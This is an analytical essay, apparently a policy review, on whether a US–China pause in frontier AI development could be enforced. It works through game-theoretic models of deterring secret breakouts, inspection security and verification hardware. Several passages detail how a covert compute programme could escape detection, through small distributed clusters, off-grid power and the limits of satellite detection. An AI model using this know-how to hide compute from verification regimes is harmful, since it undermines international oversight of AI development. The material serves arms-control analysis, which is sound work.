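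An agreement made while power is shifting may fail for two main reasons. A promise that makes sense to keep today may not make sense after the shift, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous. Intentions can also change, since voters replace leaders and power changes people. Good evidence of what this year's administration intends is therefore a poor guide to what an administration with a decisive advantage would intend in 2035.

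Because of these obstacles, most of the usual ways to show good faith fail. An aggressive state would also be willing to spend heavily on looking peaceful, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful state does from avoiding an attack until it has won. Public vows restrain a leader only if someone would later punish the leader for breaking them. American voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited the United States, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it.

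Patell and Guest think a deposit that a state would lose if it attacked has more promise. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because they would remain usable, the United States could leave them there indefinitely, which avoids the problem of a state waiting to get its deposit back before it attacks.

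The deposit would have to be worth more than A could gain by breaking the agreement. If A gets 0.70 of the benefits under the agreement and could take all of them by breaking it, A would gain 0.30. If the benefits are worth $10 trillion, the deposit would have to exceed $3 trillion, over ten times American private investment in AI in 2025. Chips lose value quickly, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. It might also be strong enough to seize the deposit, though it would then have to defeat its rival and the host country at once.

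Another approach is to make abuse impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and rivals would have to check that there were no secret systems without this rule. A system that refused to design weapons might still produce research that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the rule. Locking the rule into every later system would make those systems harder to correct if something else went wrong.

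Smaller measures include giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. These would not reassure a rival that was certain it was about to lose its independence, but few rivals would be certain. For the rest, partial reassurance could be enough to prevent a war, even if no promise were fully believable. Suppose China thinks there is a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States would get it first, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined chance is 6%. If China thought that attacking first carried a 5% risk of an equally bad nuclear war, it might attack. If reassurance lowered the 30% estimate to 15%, the combined chance would fall to 3%, and China would no longer have this reason to attack.

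### Terms that can adjust

A fixed split can hold through large shifts in power when a race would be dangerous. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, an agreement that gives A 0.70 is better than a race for both sides as long as A's race share stays between about 0.56 and 0.94. In the slow-diffusion case, with a 2% risk and costs of 0.03, a split in the middle of the range fails once A's race share moves about four points either way. Automatic adjustments therefore matter most when the race is fairly safe.

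The terms could follow an index of production capacity. Suppose the agreement always gives A the middle of the bargaining range. If A's race share falls from 0.75 to 0.60, its share of the benefits falls from 0.70 to 0.58, and each side is still 0.15 better off than in a race. Because A keeps half the surplus, the deal can hold even if A's race share falls to 0.50.

But an index gives both sides a reason to build. If a new factory raises B's race share by five points, it raises B's share under the agreement by four, so B would spend up to 0.04 to build it. A would then build one of its own. If each spent 0.04 and the ratio ended where it began, they would have wasted more than a quarter of the surplus. The choice of measure also matters, since an index based on processor dies would overstate China's strength while China lacked enough advanced memory.

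**Caps on growth** deal with this problem by limiting the factories themselves, as Chadefaux's argument suggests. They also keep each year's shift in power small. The side that expected to grow gives up the most, so the other side should compensate it. If China agreed to build fewer chip factories, for example, the United States could guarantee it a supply of chips. China would need protection against a later cutoff, such as a large stockpile or the right to resume building.

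A **scheduled review** lets the parties change the terms before one of them leaves. The consequences of a failed review matter more than how often reviews take place. If the agreement lapses, B, the rising side, can threaten a race and push A down to its race payoff. In that case, A refuses to sign if it expects its race share to fall below 0.69. If the old terms continue instead, B can credibly threaten to leave only when a race would give it more than those terms do. With a starting split of 0.70 for A, the deal could then survive a fall in A's race share to about 0.35, as long as B gave up no more than it had to and demanded no more than it could get from a race.

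The agreement should also allow early reviews, because a leak or a sudden advance could happen before the next scheduled one. Either side might abuse an early review to reopen terms it disliked. Allowing early reviews only after a measurable event, such as a factory reaching a certain output, would limit this.

**Staged concessions** work best with things that one side can stop supplying. The United States could release chips or access to its models in small instalments and halt them if China broke the terms, but China would keep any algorithm it had received. Chips and access should therefore come first and the most valuable algorithms last. No instalment should be large enough to take the recipient past a threshold where its power would jump.

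## How much monitoring would deter a secret breakout?

A pause passes the compliance test only if inspectors would catch enough secret breakouts. In the example at the start, they had to catch 64% of attempts to deter country B from cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much monitoring a pause would need and whether both countries would pay for it.

In the model, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable, continue safety research and keep adding chips. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either complies or advances secretly. When inspectors find a secret advance in time, the other country decides whether to restart its own programme.

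### Four payoffs

Gan supposes that each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at an additional 4. In a race, each can expect half of that control, worth 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
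| Both countries pause | 2.5 to each | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| One breaks out and gets no answer | 3.2 to that country | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both race | 1.0 to each | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| One waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 to the one that waits | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race, so the agreement passes the participation test. But without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

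In this example, the agreement gives each country half of the control, the same share it would get from a race. Matching the race shares can persuade governments to sign, but both still want to cheat because a successful breakout brings all of the control.

### The least that deters and the most that both will pay

If inspectors catch a fraction c of breakouts in time, and the other side then restarts, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2c on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is the worse choice once c exceeds about 32%. This threshold is half the one in the earlier example because a country that complies here already gets most of what a breakout could bring.

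The monitoring this takes depends on the response window. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if one side were cheating. The chance that they find nothing in w months is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

A successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than a race, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more. With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a continuing breach.

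There is also an upper limit on m. Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27, and cooperating raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. This maximum equals the minimum needed for deterrence when the window is 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, deterring a breakout requires more monitoring than either country will accept.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. On the day it stops, the leader therefore has 12 months to respond to a breakout, provided it can restart at once.

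The gap in capability then stays fixed, but compute doubles every six months. With research speed rising as the square root of compute, a follower that waits two years before cheating can do research four times as fast as it could at the start. It catches up in 5.74 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring to each country | What a joint pause is then worth |
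|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, a joint pause is worth less than the 1.0 each country gets from a race. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, even though the leader is as far ahead as on the first day.

A fixed inspection standard would therefore go out of date. Detecting a breach within ten months is soon enough at the beginning, but if a breakout begins in month 12, inspectors would detect it only after the follower has overtaken the leader.

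The date depends heavily on what monitoring costs and how quickly the other side can restart. For a pause planned to last 36 months, these are the last months in which the agreement can hold:

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the base cost | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Base cost | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

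The 31.8 is a limit of the example. After that month, the pause would end on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

Planning a longer pause does not help. In a variant with slower AI progress and a planned pause of 72 months, the date is month 19.1. Plan A's main pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

Slower growth in compute would keep the window open longer. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the window would close at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If compute did not grow at all, the window would stay open. A cap on the stock of chips would therefore keep the window from shrinking, which a ban on training runs alone would not do.

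Governments could also lengthen the window by protecting algorithms. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### When the rivals are more alike

A follower that depends less on copying does not slow down as it closes the gap, so it leaves the leader less time to respond. Gan changes one feature of the example at a time:

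| Change | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, down from 81% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | 4.4 | never |
| Equal capability, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never |
| Equal capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
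| Equal capability, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |
| The leader's race share is 45% | 12.0 | 25.7 |
| The leader's race share is 55% | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| The leader's race share is 60% | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |

A follower whose compute matches the leader's needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the original follower. No agreement can start at the base cost, but one can at half that cost, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

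If two countries have equal AI capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating side ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. An agreement is possible only if a lead has to be substantial to be decisive. Plan A could bring the two countries close to equal capability, because it publishes algorithms and raises the ceiling on capability at the same rate for both. Its stability would then depend on how large a lead is decisive, which nobody knows.

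Gan's growth rate, a doubling every six months, is probably too pessimistic. It amounts to fourfold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Davidson's figures for Plan A imply that compute roughly doubles each year after 2033. In the formula for two equal countries with a decisive lead of 12 months, the last date moves from month 12.4 to about month 17 with Epoch AI's rate and about month 22 with Davidson's.

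The leader may cheat too. The main example fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months, even though the leader's number of chips is also growing. If a leader's breakout is decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, accounting for that growth moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

### A matched split tempts the weaker side most

A country with a small race share gets little from an agreement that gives it the same share, but a successful breakout would still give it full control. It therefore has more reason than its rival to cheat and less reason to pay for monitoring. This is why raising the leader's race share from 50% to 60% shortens the agreement's life by 16 months.

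A more equal split would restore most of that time. Suppose a race would divide control 60:40 but the agreement gives each country half. By Gan's formulas, the agreement could then hold until about month 17, compared with month 2.9 under the matched split. Before paying for monitoring, the leader would still get a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause and only 1.24 from a race. In the base example, the middle of the bargaining range was also closer to equal than the race share was, so participation and compliance both favour a more equal split here.

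The split cannot fix every problem. If the leader's race share is 0.75, as in the base example, the follower would get 0.4 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. The follower would therefore not respond to a breakout by the leader, and the leader could cheat without fear. With these values, the follower's threat to restart is believable only if its own race share is above one third.

### Would the other side really restart?

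A country that discovers a breach has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost doesn't affect whether it restarts development. In Gan's base case, restarting adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, which lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2. The country recovers half of the control if it avoids catastrophe, and at a 60% chance this is worth 1.2. The gain exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the country restarts, and its rival can expect it to.

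In the model, no amount of monitoring can deter a secret breakout if a race is dangerous enough, because the follower knows that the leader would rather wait and hope than race in response. The simulations give racing from the start of the pause an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, recovering half of the control is worth only 0.4 to the leader, less than the extra development cost alone. With the other inputs unchanged, the leader's threat to race stops being credible once the risk from a race passes about 53%.

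Shared danger therefore makes an agreement more valuable, as bargaining theory predicts, but it also weakens the threat that deters cheating, which is that the other country will start racing too. Threatening to disable the violator's data centres would be different, because the injured country could carry out that threat without joining a dangerous race itself.

Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, so the threat to restart eventually becomes credible. On the high-risk path, where unrestrained development carries a 75% risk, Gan finds that this takes 6.1 months and that the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. Something else would have to make the two countries comply before then. If the risk were 25%, the threat would be credible from the first day, but there would be much less danger to avoid, so the agreement could hold only until month 0.1, or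 month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

Committing both countries to the same safety research would help in the base case. It cuts the simulated risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of a joint pause to 2.6, shortens the window the pause needs to 5.4 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The extra inspection is worthwhile if it adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

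That benefit depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, shows that governments can guarantee both a limit on risk and a deadline only if they can rule out the possibility that safety research is very unproductive. In the agreement model, Gan does not measure that productivity but sets it so that a 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 40%.

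### How far to trust these dates

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring, which looks very high if it includes only money. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86, almost 30% of the combined value it places on survival and half the control. If that combined value were $5 trillion, each country would be spending about $1.4 trillion on monitoring. In contrast, Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

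These figures cover different things, because hardware in declared data centres cannot find undeclared ones. But at a tenth of the assumed cost, both countries could afford enough monitoring for the example's whole period. The expense of monitoring alone is therefore unlikely to end such an agreement as early as month 18.9. Inspection can also expose military secrets, and the model leaves out this harm, which could be much larger than the expense.

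Deterrence also gives a country little protection if its rival attempts a breakout anyway. Monitoring that is just enough to remove the average gain from cheating still lets 68% of breakouts succeed. Keeping the chance of success below 10% on the first day would take 0.19 findings per month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The most monitoring that both countries would accept catches about half of all breakouts within the first 12-month window.

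A small error about the rival's values could make deterrence fail. If one government valued sole control at 5 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch 39% of its breakouts to deter it, and it would cheat if they caught only 32%.

Even with adequate monitoring, the countries may not cooperate. If each expects the other to advance secretly, each does best by advancing too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A rumour of cheating could end a pause that both countries would have preferred to keep.

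The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, but its calibration gives some reason to doubt this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the 36 months are over, the follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Its breakout matters only if it can use the temporary lead, perhaps for a disabling cyberattack, before the leader recovers. If finishing first is what counts, the leader's temptation to cheat is the greater concern.

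Gan also assumes that a secret programme can use the follower's entire research capacity. Inspectors who had counted and sealed most of the chips would prevent that. Suppose the follower could use only 1.5% of its chips, the share that Alexander's source thinks inspectors might miss. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores growth in compute, catching up would then take about 26 months instead of 12. Counting chips therefore gives the other side more time to respond, even if inspectors are no better at finding secret training runs.

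This single-author working paper has had little outside scrutiny. The author used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output. The companion paper carries the same disclosure. Readers can reproduce the two limits on monitoring with a calculator, but would have to rerun the code to check the catch-up times. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them as rough estimates.

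The prediction that the window will shrink is more credible than any particular date. If compute grows while the frontier stays frozen, the window shrinks under a wide range of inputs, but changing one uncertain number moves the date by many months.

### Could inspectors find a breakout in time?

Gan assumes that findings arrive at a steady rate and are always true. In practice, the rate would depend on the size of what inspectors were looking for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. It concludes that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden facilities becomes impractical before monitoring known ones or tracking new chips does.

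Public records are more useful for finding out who owns AI chips than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors could find more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

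A cheating country faces a trade-off, because a small hidden programme is hard to find but slow. Splitting the work among many buildings would ease the trade-off, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training models across many small clusters. A large programme is easier to find partly because it uses more power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. But a government could generate that much off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

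More efficient chips would gradually make satellites less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a building just small enough to escape notice could contain about 2.6 times as much computing power after two years. If the cost of each finding rose at the same rate, Gan's agreement could last only until about month 8.

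Better tracking could offset this. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored building, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. The hidden stock would then stop growing, so a programme that relied on it would gain much less speed from waiting. Spies and informers, as well as satellites, could help reveal a secret data centre.

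False alarms would make the agreement less valuable. Suppose inspectors wrongly report a breach in 1% of months and each report restarts the race. The chance of at least one false report in 36 months is about 30%, which lowers the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to about 2.05. Each country would then pay 30% less for monitoring. Negotiators could require a second source to confirm a breach before anyone restarts, but waiting for confirmation would use up part of the response window.

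### What the first to defect gains

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also has a simpler way to compare agreements. It asks how likely a country would be to win the race if it were the first to break the deal. Let U be the value of winning relative to the value of the agreement, q the risk of catastrophe in a race, and P the chance that the first defector wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side defects if:

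U × (1 − q) × P < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as P is below 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 0.56, so even a modest head start could make the agreement unstable. If the risk is then raised to a third, the threshold rises to 0.75.

Above a certain risk, defection is never worthwhile, however large the head start. The paper gives this threshold as 1/U, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U, which is the same only when U is 2. If U is 1.5, the threshold is one third rather than two thirds.

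The model assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. The paper concedes that governments would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI, which would make defection more tempting. The model also omits the cost of monitoring, so a deal could satisfy the inequality and still be too expensive to police.

The paper uses the criterion to choose between two designs. In a verification-based agreement, devices on the chips report what the chips are doing, but each government can still use its chips as it likes. If one side defects, the other can switch its chips to the forbidden work as soon as it finds out, which keeps P close to one half.

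In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires approval from several states, so a government cannot simply withdraw. But if a government secretly bypasses the rules, its rivals' chips are still restricted when the rivals discover the breach. Removing those restrictions may take a long time, so P is higher. The paper therefore predicts that verification-based agreements will be more stable in most cases.

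With verification alone, both sides keep large amounts of compute that they could redirect at once, so a breach could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. A ruleset would be safer if a few hours of forbidden computing could be decisive, because the other side could not respond in time. In April 2025, the paper did not find it plausible that so little computing could be decisive.

Gan's model represents the main disadvantage of a ruleset as a slower restart. If unlocking chips took two months, the agreement would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Governments that want to enforce the rules through chips should therefore agree beforehand on how an injured party could unlock its own chips after a confirmed breach, and make sure the violator could not block this.

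## Would rivals accept the inspection that limits require?

Gan's model leaves out the harm inspectors can do with what they learn. A team that checks a data centre for forbidden work may find out who uses the building, how to disable it and how its engineers train their best models. A government that expects its rival to exploit such knowledge may refuse inspection even if it does not intend to cheat.

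### Why states seldom limit arms

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) apply Fearon's question to arms races, asking why states don't reach a settlement beforehand and save the expense. They argue that the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by allowing the other side to inspect.

In their model, one state could arm and the other tries to detect it. (Similar results hold when both can arm.) The first state decides whether to admit inspectors, who make cheating easier to detect. If the other state does detect cheating, it can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. A deal that relies on inspectors has to meet two conditions:

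- **Transparency.** Inspectors must catch cheating often enough that the inspected state expects to lose more from detection than it would gain by arming.
- **Security.** The inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or race than keep the deal. Take what that government could get by turning on the state it has inspected, and add what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The sum must not exceed the value of the deal to both.

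If inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. Deals become impossible when spies and satellites can't monitor compliance well enough on their own and any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much else about the state being inspected.

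The base example shows how the two conditions interact. A race is worth 0.55 to A and 0.15 to B, and a safe agreement is worth 1 to the two together. Suppose A inspects B, and a successful secret breakout would be worth 0.60 to B. Suppose also that perfect inspection would raise A's payoff from turning on B by a certain amount, and that weaker inspection would raise it in proportion. If A offers B the largest share it can afford, inspectors must catch at least this many breakouts:

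| What perfect inspection would add to A's payoff from conflict | Share of breakouts inspectors must catch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| 0.10 | 43% |
| 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| More than 0.30 | no level of inspection works |

As A learns more, it needs a larger share to stay in the agreement, which leaves less to reward B for complying. The limit of 0.30 equals the surplus from settling. This surplus is larger when governments expect a dangerous race, so they can tolerate more exposure. In the earlier estimates, the surplus was 0.08 if AI spreads slowly and safely, and 0.60 if a race carries a 50% risk of catastrophe.

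### Why this is not a money cost

Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of inspection out of their model because inspectors usually cost very little compared with an arms race or a war. They accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal, but suspect that this is rare. The hardware for verifying Plan A would also cost little by comparison.

The security risk of inspection is harder to resolve than the expense. Two rival governments, A and B, can split the expense, or one can pay it all, and engineers can reduce it. But if inspections show A where B's defences are weak, A gains an advantage that it cannot credibly promise not to use. Compensating B for the risk would leave A just as able to attack. B could end the expense by expelling the inspectors, but A would still know what they had seen.

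### Iraq, shipyards and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Most of the disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so a thorough inspection would also reveal how to get past his guards. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide.

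After the invasion, investigators searched Iraq at modest cost, so money was not the obstacle to inspection. Coe and Vaynman's account competes with the suggestion that Saddam wanted his enemies to suspect he was armed. Their account has good evidence, because captured recordings include Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspection, which Britain refused. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it, which could have damaged British security even if no one attacked Britain.

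In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile-related site at any time. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, inspectors instead monitored a missile factory with a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the monitoring good enough.

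The missile case is the most persuasive, since the weapons and the two countries stayed the same while the inspection method changed. But the Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds of talks, and the new leaders came to believe that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Nobody knows how much of that spending better inspection methods could have prevented.

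### Two properties that decide how hard inspection is

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors must examine the technology more closely. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn about much else.

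They classified 24 military technologies by these properties and compared the attempts to control them:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspection |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

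Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Only close inspection could have settled whether such a spacecraft was a weapon, and the Reagan administration said inspection could reveal secrets about both military and civilian spacecraft.

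A nuclear enrichment plant can also serve civilian or military purposes, but inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They did not raise concerns about the rest of their defences, and West Germany eventually accepted inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterward might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be useless against a system that nobody could bring back under control.

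### Chips, data centres and training runs

Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion is about AI systems, and their data leave out components such as microprocessors. But they say most of the technologies they left out would count as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. By that standard, chips also belong in the dead zone, because the same chip can serve a hospital or an army.

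But a cap on all chips avoids this problem. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1920s in a footnote. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and spies could probably have verified the ban, but the powers would have lost the economic value of cars and lorries. Under a compute cap, states would make a milder version of this trade, accepting limits on civilian use in exchange for less intrusive inspection.

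Large data centres are easy to recognise, but one building may run work for banks, laboratories and intelligence agencies. Inspectors checking one customer's work could learn about the others. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping military work in separate declared buildings, although a rival would then want to know how many chips those buildings held.

**Training runs** are the hardest to inspect. A forbidden run may use the same machines as permitted work, so an inspector needs evidence about the computation itself. Collecting that evidence could expose the code, data and finished models that companies guard most carefully. Enforcing a rule about training would therefore require more inspection than rivals would accept, unless inspectors can check compliance without seeing those secrets, as they did at the missile factory.

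### What inspectors would check

The simplest task is counting chips and recording where they are. *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which chip factories would ship only to licensed customers, and both countries would move their existing chips into data centres that the other side could audit. Auditors in the factories would check that new chips also went to those data centres. This would establish how much declared compute each side had, but not what it was used for. The records would also give each side a list of the other's most valuable targets.

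This method is the closest to ready, since the United States already restricts who can buy advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the amount and location of compute among the things inspectors could verify at the time or soon after.

Looking for undeclared chips would be far more intrusive if inspectors had to enter military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think Iran could not safely have accepted more monitoring. A compute treaty might similarly send inspectors to commercial data centres and leave other sites to intelligence agencies.

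**Checking declared uses** means comparing what a data centre's operator says the chips did with evidence of what they did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable that carries information in or out. Each device computes a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor can later demand the original data behind a fingerprint, and if the operator supplies different data, it won't match.

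The data would then go to a secure facility for checking. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a facility that has no connection to the outside world and doesn't require either country to trust the other's chips. Confidential data stays on the site, and the auditors learn only what both sides agreed to disclose. According to the working paper, operators could add the equipment to existing data centres. Inspectors would still need to visit and check the wiring, so they would see the building's layout and security.

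Such a system could show that declared work happened, but not whether it was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not cover undeclared computers.

The equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* a pilot it is building on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design. But Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions about tapping fast optical cables and whether factories could make enough of the devices in time. Alexander thought in July 2026 that the technology could be ready in one to two years. He helped write Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations developing these tools, so a government should ask for an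 independent estimate.

**On-chip mechanisms** would build the check into the hardware, for example through a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program it runs, or a component that monitors traffic to the chip's memory. They could give more direct evidence than a device on a cable, and in principle they need to disclose very little. But each government would have to trust that its rival had not hidden a flaw in them that could expose data or let the rival switch the chips off. Any version that needs newly designed chips would also take longer to introduce than equipment added to existing ones.

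Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove some of this need for trust. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company could prove that a training run followed the rules while keeping its model secret. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* reports that recent reviews describe these proofs as impractical for the largest models, but argues that a different design could make them practical. It also says that current rules based on training compute rely on companies' own reports.

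**Human inspectors inside laboratories** could examine what the other methods miss, such as whether a new algorithm is dangerous. They need no new hardware, but they would see the most valuable secrets. One of Plan A's authors has estimated what three arrangements would give away:

| Arrangement | Progress that would leak and help a covert project | Safety-relevant information that would reach outsiders |
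|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release agreed safety findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send only an occasional yes-or-no signal | 7% | none |

These figures are guesses, and they assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data. Still, they show why Plan A's preference for publication is a real concession. Publication would teach the public much more about the risks, but it would also teach anyone running a secret project.

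Officials would still face hard decisions even with better evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone still has to decide whether a discrepancy in the compute records is an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project.

### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The group thinks the US figure is probably similar but has studied it less. If China owns 8% of the world's compute, the diverted share would be about 6% of China's own. Alexander says inspectors might fail to find 1.5% of existing chips, which is a different measure from the share of compute diverted.

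One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal in its first ten years, including cases in which the project is only on course to do so and forces the governments to react. This estimate is a judgment, since nobody has ever run such an inspection system or tried to beat one. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

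The 20% is surprisingly high given how small the hidden project would be. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide, half of which are doing AI research. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, the open projects would together work about 14 times as fast as the hidden one. But they would lose much of that advantage during a pause, while the hidden project kept going with published algorithms. In the simplest version of Gan's model, a follower using 6% of its chips would pass a frozen leader in about 21 months.

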